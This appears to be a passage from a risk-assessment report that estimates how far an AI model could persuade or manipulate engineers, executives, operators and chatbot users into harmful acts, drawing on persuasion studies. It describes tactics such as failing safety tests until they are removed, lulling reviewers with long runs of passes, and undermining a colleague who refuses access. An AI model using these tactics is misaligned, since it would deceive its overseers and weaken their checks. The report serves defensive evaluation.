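A well-known result seems to contradict this, but the Levers experiments deserve more weight because they were much larger and compared personalised and unpersonalised models directly. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set GPT-4 against human debaters. With personal data about its opponent, GPT-4 was the more persuasive in 64.4 percent of the pairs where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without the data, its lead over humans was not significant, as PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* reports. This difference in significance doesn't show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the two leads could be fairly close in size.

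Personal data therefore barely changes the rating for task D. Task C is harder to judge because none of these trials gave a model information comparable to what an assistant gathers over weeks of listening to one operator. That information goes far beyond nine demographic details and includes which arguments the operator has accepted before.

The presence of other people can reduce a model's influence. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants discussed their eating habits with a persuasive agent, in some conditions alongside a second agent that the first was also trying to persuade. Participants whose companion resisted changed their attitudes less than those with no companion. Participants whose companion was persuaded changed more than those whose companion resisted, but not significantly more than those with no companion. The companion was an AI, so this is only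 indirect evidence about a sceptical colleague, but it gives some support to having the executives in task B discuss the memo with someone who doubts it. The evidence is too weak to quantify the effect or justify changing the multiplier.

### Voice and face

The intuition that richer channels are more persuasive is strongest for voice, where the evidence is weakest. The most direct comparison is *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a trial in which 576 Americans discussed sustainability with a speaking avatar or a text chatbot, or had no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Everyone then made four simulated purchases, choosing between products with more and less packaging. People who talked to the unnamed woman made about 0.4 more sustainable choices out of four than people who used the text chatbot, which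 had a similar persona and the same facts.

The avatar's advantage is real, but it doesn't give a usable multiplier, because the text chatbot's effect was almost exactly zero (0.002 choices) and dividing by so small a number gives a meaningless ratio. Voice, face and the act of speaking aloud also changed together, so any of them could be responsible. The unnamed avatar had no significant advantage over text on environmental attitudes, and no version changed people's willingness to donate or share information. The design may also have put text at a disadvantage. Every agent was instructed to offer one comparison about refills where relevant and otherwise give figures only on request, but text models usually change people's minds by supplying many facts.

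Smaller trials add little evidence about the channel. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* included 24 people who spoke with a model, which persuaded them more than a control conversation did. However, the analysis did not compare audio with text, participants could read a transcript as they talked, and each audio clip lasted at most 30 seconds. *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared text, voice and a lifelike avatar, using 92 people who talked to an AI version of their older selves. The three formats did not differ significantly in how connected people felt to their future selves. With around 23 people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up, and feeling connected to one's future self is quite different from being persuaded.

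Larger voice trials exist, but they have no text condition. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes phone conversations between 4,300 people and AI agents with male or female voices. The voice's gender made no overall difference, although female voices were less persuasive when they argued against gender stereotypes. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 British participants either spoke with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes or recorded their own views as a control. When the model was told to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, but was not told to persuade, it moved people by 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This is close to the 10 points out of 100 that GPT-4o achieved by text in the Levers experiments. The topics and instructions differ too much for a proper comparison, but the result gives no sign that voice multiplies a model's influence.

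Voice might also make models less persuasive. The spoken conversations in Frantzi and colleagues' trial came to about 1,300 words in ten minutes, counting both speakers. In the text trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the model alone wrote around 1,750 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. A cap on reply length accounts for some of this gap, but people also generally read faster than anyone can comfortably talk. If models persuade mainly by making many claims, they would be less persuasive in speech.

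In return, speech might offer warmth and rapport. Frantzi and colleagues found that flattering, conflict-avoiding behaviour made people feel that the model agreed with them and argued well, but it was not associated with how much their opinions changed. This behaviour appeared in at least 87 percent of conversations in every condition, so the study had few conversations without it for comparison. Rapport built in ten minutes may also be a poor guide to rapport built over six weeks.

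OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o are sometimes cited as evidence that voice is safer than text, but they don't show whether people are easier to persuade by speech or by text, because they compared AI speech with human speech and AI text with human text. The model is also more than two years old. In the results quoted by Willison (2024), which covered more than 3,800 people, AI audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human clips, and AI voice conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human ones. OpenAI rated persuasion by voice as low risk and by text as marginally medium, according to The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text*.

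### A pass/fail signal

An AI that can output almost nothing is at the opposite extreme from a talking avatar. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed a related idea in a 2012 paper on "oracle" AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They recognised that an oracle could still manipulate whoever reads its answers, and considered restricting its output as a partial defence. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

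Task A restricts the channel about as much as possible, because a pass/fail result carries only one bit of information. An engineer who looks at one result a minute for 20 hours receives 1,200 bits, enough to encode about 150 characters of ordinary text. That is less than a tenth of the average reply in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. No engineer would be looking for a hidden message in the results, either.

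The model can still influence people through the pattern of results. It could write code that fails whenever one safety test runs, until the engineers decide the test is broken and remove it. It could also produce thousands of passes in a row so that the engineers stop reviewing its work closely. Both tactics work by deceiving the engineers, so the multiplier can't be zero.

Task A's multiplier is small only if the engineers see nothing else. Error messages, log files, file names and code comments may all be text the model wrote. An engineer who opens the code to find out why it failed is reading a static document, so task A then needs a multiplier closer to task B's.

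### The multipliers

| Channel | Multiplier | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail signal (task A) | 0.01 | 0.001–0.05 | Assumption |
| Static memo (task B) | 0.7 | 0.6–1 | Measured for 200-word messages |
| Live text at human length and speed | 0.7 | 0.6–0.8 | Measured in one trial |
| Live text (task D) | 1 | – | Reference |
| Voice (task C) | 1.2 | 0.8–1.5 | Assumption |

The ranges are judgements, not statistical margins of error. The top of the range for voice is based on the assumption that speech adds about as much to live text as conversation adds to a static message. The bottom is lower because speech is slower. The measured values come from changes in attitude, so applying them to actions is a further assumption.

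They also compare whole encounters rather than equal amounts of time. In the Levers experiments, a message that took about a minute to read had 70 percent of the effect of a nine-minute conversation, so the message was much more persuasive per minute. Applying 0.7 to each hour of reading would therefore be a mistake.

The table only partly supports the idea that richer channels are riskier. Live conversation is more persuasive than a short message, but limiting the model to human speed in conversation reduces its persuasiveness about as much as having it send a message instead. Personal data adds a few percent, and an unconvinced companion may weaken the effect. Adding voice to a text conversation probably matters less than adding conversation to static text, though the trials can't rule out the opposite. The step from a signal to a memo is by far the largest in the table, at a factor of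 70. Nobody seems to have measured it, and it rests on the argument that a model sending one bit at a time has very little to persuade with.

Moving from one end of the uncertainty range to the other changes the score for task A by a factor of 50, but the score for the voice assistant by a factor of less than two. A scorer should therefore check exactly what appears on the engineers' screens before debating how persuasive a synthetic voice is.

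## Rating the contact time

The channel multipliers compare whole encounters of about ten minutes. The operator in task C will spend 240 hours with the voice assistant, about as long as a thousand of the 14-minute conversations in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. No persuasion trial seems to have given anyone that much contact, so a scorer has to work out how the risk grows with time. That depends on what the model gains from the extra hours.

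### What extra hours give the model

More contact time lets the model make more arguments. It also gives the model more chances to reach the operator when they are easier to persuade, such as on an afternoon when they are tired and a safety check is holding up the work. Over time, the model can build a relationship with the operator, so that by week six they trust it with something they would have questioned in week one.

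Extra argument has diminishing returns. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion, judging by a comparison of prompting strategies. That rate can't hold for long, because a model making 37 claims every 14 minutes, or about 160 an hour, would move people by 48 points an hour and reach the end of the 100-point scale in a little over two hours. Hackenburg and colleagues found a close fit between persuasion and the logarithm of the number of claims, which means that each doubling of claims adds the same amount. Their capped and uncapped models, with 12 and 37 claims, differed by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, going from 120 hours to 240 would add no more than going from a quarter of an hour to half an hour.

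Opportunities to manipulate are different, because each working day brings more of them, no matter how many the model has already had. If the model builds a relationship with someone, later hours could even be riskier than earlier ones.

### Three curves

Let $p$ be the chance that a person has done the harmful act after $h$ hours, and let $\lambda$ be the chance per hour. Three simple curves are

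$$p = \lambda h \quad \text{(linear)}$$

$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda h} \quad \text{(constant hazard)}$$

$$p = \lambda \min(h, H) \quad \text{(saturating)}$$

where $H$ is a cap, beyond which further hours add nothing. The table uses a cap of five hours and two invented values of $\lambda$.

| Curve | Chance per hour | 1 hour | 10 hours | 240 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 1% | 10% | 240% |
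| Constant hazard | 1% | 1% | 9.5% | 91% |
| Saturating | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Linear | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Constant hazard | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Saturating | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

At 1 percent per hour, the linear curve gives an impossible risk of 240 percent at 240 hours. The constant-hazard curve avoids this by applying the 1 percent risk to each hour separately. The operator then has about a 9 percent chance of getting through all 240 hours safely, which puts the risk at about 91 percent.

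When the hourly risk is tiny, the linear and constant-hazard curves are nearly identical, so a scorer can use whichever is easier. The saturating curve is about 50 times lower than either at 240 hours, so the main question is whether hour 200 still adds risk.

A constant hazard probably overstates the risk of long contact, because some people are harder to persuade than others. Suppose half of all operators would never grant the permission, and the other half have a 2 percent chance per hour of granting it. The average chance in the first hour is still 1 percent, but the total after 240 hours is about 50 percent instead of 91 percent, because nearly everyone who could be persuaded has been. An operator who has refused the same request for a month would probably never grant it.

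### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most direct evidence on long contact comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the covert group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income for the next eight weeks, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction to argue. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

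Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. They also counted answers to a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as votes. Covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

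Most of the contact had nothing to do with basic income. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot raised the subject in 3.4 percent of them, or roughly two per person. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even with these additions, four in ten people never encountered it.

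The rarity of covert mentions explains only part of the gap. Among people who encountered the argument because they were in the covert group, the estimated effect was 0.068 SD, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The effect was also no larger for people whose conversations were expected to touch on the subject more often. The researchers made this prediction by replaying each person's earlier conversations. The third with the highest predictions went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest. Weekly surveys showed no build-up in the effect over the eight weeks.

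This is weak evidence for a saturating curve. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of persuasive conversations, the top third would have moved by roughly 0.05 SD and the bottom third by 0.02, and the experiment was too imprecise to detect a difference that small. The experiment does show that hours with a chatbot can be a very poor measure of influence. All three groups used the chatbot about equally over the eight weeks, but the covert mentions moved people only about a tenth as far as one open conversation did.

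It shows much less about a model with a goal of its own. The instruction deliberately restrained the chatbot, which could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and not at all if no opening came. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar covert instruction, attitudes moved by 0.168 SD, about five times as much as in the main experiment.

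Exposure was also low because political topics rarely came up. Economic problems appeared in only 1.8 percent of conversations, and other political subjects were rarer. The chatbot's replies were also not aimed at getting a particular person to take a particular action. A small average shift across thousands of voters could include large shifts in a few of them, and one operator granting one permission is enough to cause the harm in task C.

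An assistant that works with the same operator every day has none of these handicaps. Its work concerns the systems that the operator controls, so a case for wider access can come up naturally on any day. People in the covert group noticed more bias and more attempts to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using the chatbot, but an operator whose company has chosen the assistant may have to keep using it anyway.

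### How long a change of mind lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the people in their attitude trials after a median of ten months and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity trial, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

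Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40 percent of the effect survived each month, about 0.01 percent would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about 15 percent. The two studies used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough. The social media test fits the same pattern, since 60 percent of its effect remained after three weeks.

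Effects on choices may last longer in some cases, though the evidence is thin. When Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn retested their participants after two months, people assigned to the beluga whale avatar still made about 0.66 more sustainable choices out of four than those who had talked to nobody. But only half of the original participants came back, some had talked to the avatar again in between, and none of the other avatars had a clear lasting effect.

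How much decay matters depends on when the person acts and whether anyone can undo the act. A brief change of mind is enough to lead someone to an irreversible act. If an executive in task B reads the memo in the morning and releases the system that afternoon, it makes no difference that the argument would have seemed weaker later. A permission in task C may be reversible in principle, but it stays in force until somebody revokes it, even if the operator would no longer grant it.

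Decay reduces the risk when time passes between the persuasion and the act. A voter who talks to the chatbot in March has until November to return to their earlier view. An organisation can create a similar gap by making the executives wait a month before they sign. If the memo had moved them by 13 points, about 5 would remain after the wait, as long as they didn't reread it just before signing.

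A waiting period does less against a model that the person talks to every day, because the model can repeat its argument. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift just after a conversation levels off at about 17 points, since 40 percent of 17 plus 10 is about 17 again. Decay should therefore limit the shift in attitude, but it doesn't limit the chance that the operator eventually acts, because each conversation is another occasion to say yes. Whether people respond to the tenth conversation as they did to the first is unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it among the questions for future work.

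### Does trust grow with contact?

If trust grew steadily, $\lambda$ would rise with every week of contact, and even the constant-hazard curve would be too low. Several studies have followed people over days or weeks, and most find some growth in trust, mainly early on.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. Closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.19 SD per session, its perceived competence by 0.15 and people's willingness to take its advice by 0.08. Closeness and perceived competence grew at about the same rate whether the chatbot had access to earlier sessions, a profile of the user or neither. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice, perhaps because they found it unsettling that an unfamiliar chatbot seemed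 to know them. Everyone had all five sessions, so the study can't prove that repeated contact caused the growth.

Personal data may matter more when people ask for advice than when a model argues with them about politics. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) reports on a trial with 2,302 British participants. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, people whose model had detailed information about them reported following the advice more often than the rest. These results are self-reported, and following good advice isn't a sign of manipulation. But they suggest that someone who wants guidance may act on it after very little contact.

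Over a month, the effects are more mixed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Their sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Ratings of its helpfulness barely changed, and whether people saw it as a tool or a friend had settled by the end of the first week. So people can become attached to a model without coming to think better of it. It is unclear whether their attachment or their opinion of the model would matter more to how they respond to its requests.

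*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate at which people agreed with an AI rose from 20.9 percent to 28.5 percent over a month of sessions, with no significant increase after the second week. Trust can also fall. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49 percent of students trusted a coding assistant more after first using it and 17 percent trusted it less. After extended use, 39 percent had gained trust and 37 percent had lost it, possibly because they had seen more of its mistakes.

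An AI's mistakes don't always protect people, though. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its flaws. Those professionals are probably the closest match to the operator in task C. An ethnographic study, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), likewise found that people kept using conversational AI without needing it to be reliable, as long as they felt it let them do more.

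None of this shows that trust built over weeks makes a harmful request more likely to succeed. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. For a week, 22 people exchanged daily messages with a human and an AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 percent of people and the human with 18 percent. With so few people, the true gap could be much smaller. Nobody was asked on the first day, so the study can't show how much the week of contact contributed. In the basic income experiment, people who already trusted the chatbot moved a little more than those who didn't (0.060 SD against 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

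*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help. It had 770 Italian adults each discuss one topic with the same model in four weekly conversations, and measured trust before each conversation and opinion change after it. The conversations and ratings are public, but the paper does not report whether persuasion grew from week to week. The sample is selective, because about 2,600 people registered and most didn't finish.

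Even the longer of these studies involve little contact. Five sessions of 20 minutes come to less than two hours, and four weeks of short weekday chats come to about three hours at most. The operator in task C passes both totals on the first morning. A scorer can't assume that trust stops growing after a fortnight just because it did in people who spent a few minutes a day with a chatbot. To allow for further growth, a scorer can reasonably calculate the risk twice, with $\lambda$ as estimated and with double that value. If the estimate is 0.01 percent per hour, doubling it raises the risk over 240 hours from 2.4 percent to 4.7 percent, a small change compared with the gap between the constant-hazard and saturating curves.

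### What to record

Hours are the easiest measure to collect, since a project plan usually contains them, but they count every minute equally. Sessions are a little better because they show how often the model starts afresh, and most research on trust measures change by session or week. But people in the basic income experiment had dozens of sessions, only about two of which contained any persuasion.

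The best measure is the number of conversations that touch a decision the person controls. For the operator, that means conversations about granting access, switching off a safeguard or approving a change. With $n$ such conversations, and a chance $q$ that any one of them leads to the harmful act, the constant-hazard curve becomes

$$p = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.1 percent. If access comes up twice a day for the operator's 30 working days, $n$ is 60 and the risk is 5.8 percent. If it comes up once a week, $n$ is 6 and the risk is 0.6 percent. The operator spends 240 hours with the assistant in both cases, so a score based on hours would be the same even though the risk differs about tenfold.

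This measure also fits the evidence better. Persuasion trials estimate the effect of one conversation on one subject, so there is no need to guess how to convert that into an effect per hour. The measure also suits task B, where the executives face one decision and a third hour with the memo adds little.

To estimate $n$ before the task starts, a scorer can list the decisions that the person controls and check how often they came up when a human assistant did the same job, or during a trial week with a model that the organisation trusts more. If neither is possible, the scorer can use hours instead, with the constant-hazard curve as the cautious choice. Repeating the calculation with the saturating curve shows how much the result depends on the choice of curve.

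Either estimate of $n$ may be too low, because the model can raise a decision itself. It can also try to influence a decision beforehand, in conversations that seem to be about something else, for example by disparaging the colleague who usually refuses such requests. The scorer should recount $n$ from the logs once the work is under way, and also record the hours of contact, since they limit how much of this the model can do.

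## Rating the audience: authority and number of people

Persuasive ability, channel and contact time determine how likely the model is to get one person to do the harmful act. To estimate expected harm, a scorer also needs to know how much damage the act would do and how many people the model reaches. A staff list shows seniority and headcount, but these don't translate directly into expected harm, because seniority can mean two different things for the score and a larger audience doesn't always mean proportionally more harm.

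### Power and susceptibility

Suppose the 200 engineers in task A are senior. A scorer might raise the score because they can change how a power grid runs, or lower it because they know the grid well and may be difficult to fool. Two scorers could both write down "senior audience" and adjust the score in opposite directions.

Authority and susceptibility are separate factors in expected harm. Authority determines the severity of the harm, while susceptibility, meaning how easily the model can influence the person, affects its probability.

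A single audience rating that combines power and susceptibility can give the same score to people who pose very different risks. Suppose a scorer rates each factor from 1 to 5 and takes the average. A veteran engineer who can disconnect a substation gets 5 for power and 1 for susceptibility. A trainee who can change only their own reports gets 1 for power and 5 for susceptibility, so both average 3. If the veteran has a 1 percent chance of being manipulated into an act that does 10,000 units of harm, and the trainee has a 10 percent chance of being manipulated into one that does 10 units, the expected harm is 100 units for the veteran and 1 unit for the trainee.

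### How much does expertise protect people?

Most persuasion trials recruit members of the public who take part for pay, so they provide little evidence about engineers or executives. In the trials that compared models with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' lead was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These leads don't show how much either group changed its views. If the human persuaders did better with knowledgeable people, the lead would shrink even if the models persuaded both groups equally.

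Disagreeing with the model at the start gave limited protection. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human.

Studies of officials have mostly tested how they respond to information, not to an AI arguing with them. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) found that mayors and other officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities changed their beliefs when they learned of research findings. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) asked policymakers, aid staff and researchers to predict the effects of development programmes, showed them evidence and asked again. Policymakers were more confident than researchers at the start, despite being less familiar with the programmes. Respondents gave more weight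 to good news than to bad news and too little weight to how precise a result was. The three groups did not differ significantly in these biases, but the workshops where most of the research took place had only 162 respondents, too few to rule out a moderate difference. A model writing for the executives in task B could exploit both biases without lying, by leading with favourable results and leaving out the margins of error.

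In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials and likewise found that they had biases common among the general public, especially overconfidence.

The broadest comparison is Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. After a correction for multiple testing, the effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 cases. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result held up under many checks. However, of the 139 effects they considered relevant, only 28 were significant among citizens and 30 among elites. This weakens the result, because an experiment that affects neither group will show no difference between them. Where the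 effect on elites was significant, it differed from the effect on citizens 63 percent of the time. That figure includes differences in either direction, so elites may have responded more or less than citizens. It is probably also too high, because effects that chance has made look large are more likely to be significant.

Medicine provides better evidence on expertise, because researchers can plant a wrong answer and see who accepts it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which an AI's wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms read correctly from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The very experienced group lost about 37 points, which is about 0.6 times the 60 points lost by the inexperienced group.

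Two smaller studies found stronger protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 percent, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 percent. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage radiology residents' accuracy on malignant cases but did not reduce advanced residents' accuracy.

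People trained to use AI critically can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered advice on six cases. The other half could consult advice with errors planted in three of the cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 14.0 percentage points lower. No group worked without AI, so some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

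Experts who question a model may also expose themselves to more persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that when 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged GPT-4's answers to a business problem, the model defended those answers with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery. The article doesn't say how often the consultants gave in, and GPT-4 is several generations old. But the operator in task C could easily get into this kind of argument with the model, while someone reading a memo could not.

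A reasonable approach is to leave the ability figure unchanged for most audiences and multiply it by about 0.6 for people with long experience of the exact question. The 0.6 is a rough guess based on one experiment with scans, in which the AI wasn't trying to persuade anyone. A senior job title alone doesn't justify a discount, because executives often approve systems they couldn't build or test.

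An error in this multiplier matters less than an error in the authority rating. If the right value were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the score would be three times too high, whereas the harm that two people can do may differ by a factor of thousands.

### Rating authority

A scorer can rate each person's authority by listing the actions that person could take and placing the worst plausible one on a coarse severity scale, such as 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000 units. Job titles are a poor substitute for this list, because a technician with the password to a control system may be able to do more damage than a director.

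If people in the audience differ a lot in authority, the scorer should split them into groups. Suppose one in 10,000 of the chatbot's users in task D, or ten people, runs a hospital or something of similar importance. A rating based on the typical user would not reflect their authority.

### Decisions that need a second signature

A person who can act alone is a more attractive target than one who needs a colleague's agreement. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model had used fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

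The simplest way to handle joint approval is to attach the severity to the decision and let the approval rule change the probability. If two people must sign, the chance that both do is

$$P(\text{both sign}) = p \times c$$

where $p$ is the chance that one person signs and $c$ is the chance that the other signs too, given that the first has. With $p$ at 10 percent and independent judgements, $c$ is also 10 percent and the joint chance is 1 percent. If the second person signs 60 percent of the time after seeing the first signature, the joint chance is 6 percent. The second signature then removes less than half of the risk instead of nine tenths.

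Evidence from breast screening suggests that second opinions often aren't independent. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms, each assessed by two readers, the second of whom could look up the first's opinion. The readers agreed more often when the first was more experienced, and less often when the second was. The records didn't show which second readers had looked, and the researchers found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected. Still, an organisation that wants a useful second signature should ask for it before the second person knows what the first decided, and should give that person some information that doesn't come from the model.

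Consulting another AI may not provide an independent opinion either. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, point out that anyone can often predict what a widely available assistant will recommend by asking it the same question. They calculate how an adviser who can make this prediction should slant their own recommendation to offset the assistant's. The adviser can't offset it perfectly without knowing whether the person will consult the assistant. Still, a model writing the memo in task B could use the same tactic.

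If each of the three executives again has an independent 10 percent chance of being won over, majority rule falls between the 27 percent for approval by any one of them and the 0.1 percent for unanimity:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 2.8\%$$

Letting any one person approve is risky even without manipulation. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning people can each launch an initiative on their own judgement, it goes ahead more often than is optimal, because the person with the most favourable view decides. A persuasive memo therefore only has to convince that person.

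Requiring everyone's agreement can also make manipulation easier. If all three executives must agree to shut down a faulty system, the model has to persuade only one of them to keep it running. If it has a 10 percent chance of persuading each executive, its chance of persuading at least one is about 27 percent. A scorer should therefore consider which decisions the model might try to block, as well as which it might try to get approved.

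### At least one person, or the number of people

Suppose that the model has the same chance $p$ of moving each of $n$ people, and that the outcomes are independent. Each person resists with probability $1-p$. Independent probabilities multiply, so all $n$ people resist with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the model moves at least one is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

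The expected number of people moved is $np$, because each person adds $p$ to the average. With $p$ at 0.1 percent, the two figures are:

| People | Chance of moving at least one | Expected number moved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |

The two formulas give almost the same answer for 10 or 100 people but diverge at 1,000 or more, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent while the expected number keeps growing.

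The chance of getting at least one person to act suits harms that a single act can cause in full, such as the release of an unsafe system in task B. The expected number of people who act suits harms that grow by about the same amount with each act. Petitions and donations add up in this way, although they needn't be harmful. In the first petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect works out to about 128 extra signatures per 1,000 people. In their charity trial, the model's effect works out to about £213 in extra donations per 1,000 people.

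The wrong formula can badly distort the score. If a scorer used the chance of moving at least one person for the chatbot in task D, 5,000 harmed users would count the same as one. If they used the expected number of people moved for task B, three approvals of the same system would count as three disasters.

| Task | Example of a harmful act | Who must agree | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
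| A | Removing a safety test | One engineer, or more if colleagues review the change | Chance of at least one |
| B | Approving an unsafe system | One, two or all three executives | Chance under the approval rule |
| C | Granting a dangerous permission | The operator | $p$, since $n$ is 1 |
| D | Following harmful advice | Each user separately | Expected number |

The number $n$ should include only people who encounter the model's argument, unless $p$ already allows for those who don't. In the basic income experiment, many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues found that exposure also depended on which side the chatbot took. The argument reached 65 percent of people when the chatbot argued for basic income and 56 percent when it argued against, because arguments in favour were easier to fit naturally into a conversation.

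### When many people give way together

The formula for at least one person assumes that each person is influenced independently, but users of the same model share a source of influence. One change to a model's instructions or training can affect its conversations with every user at once. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments.

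If a model has an independent 0.1 percent chance of moving each of 1,000 people, the chance that it moves at least one is 63 percent. Suppose instead that the model has a 1 percent chance of finding an approach that works on 10 percent of people, and otherwise moves nobody. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1 percent, and the expected number moved is still one. But the chance that the model moves at least one person falls to about 1 percent, and when it succeeds, it moves about 100 people.

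Assuming independence here overstates the risk about sixtyfold when a harm needs only one person, but makes the risk look negligible when a harm needs many. If a blackout requires ten engineers to ignore the same warning, the chance is about one in nine million with independence and about 1 percent with the shared approach.

If we assume nothing about how people's responses are related, the chance of moving at least one person ranges from $p$, if everyone always gives way together, to $np$ (capped at 100 percent), if no two people ever give way together. In this example, the range is 0.1 percent to 100 percent. The expected number of people moved is one in every case.

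Differences between people have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. If one executive has a 30 percent chance of being won over and the other two have none, the average is still 10 percent, but the chance that at least one approves is 30 percent, compared with 27 percent when each has a 10 percent chance.

A scorer can start by assuming independence, which will usually overestimate the risk when one act is enough to cause the harm. For harms that need many people, the scorer should also work out what would happen if a single approach succeeded with a tenth of the audience, which would be 10,000 users in task D.

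### People who never see the output

The model can also influence people who only hear about its output from someone else. Vivalt and Coville note that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from staff. Similarly, the executives in task B might read an aide's half-page summary instead of the memo.

A summary that short contains few of the claims that seem to make models persuasive, and a careful aide may spot errors. But the executives get the conclusion from a colleague they know. Hackenburg and colleagues, who used strangers as persuaders, note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

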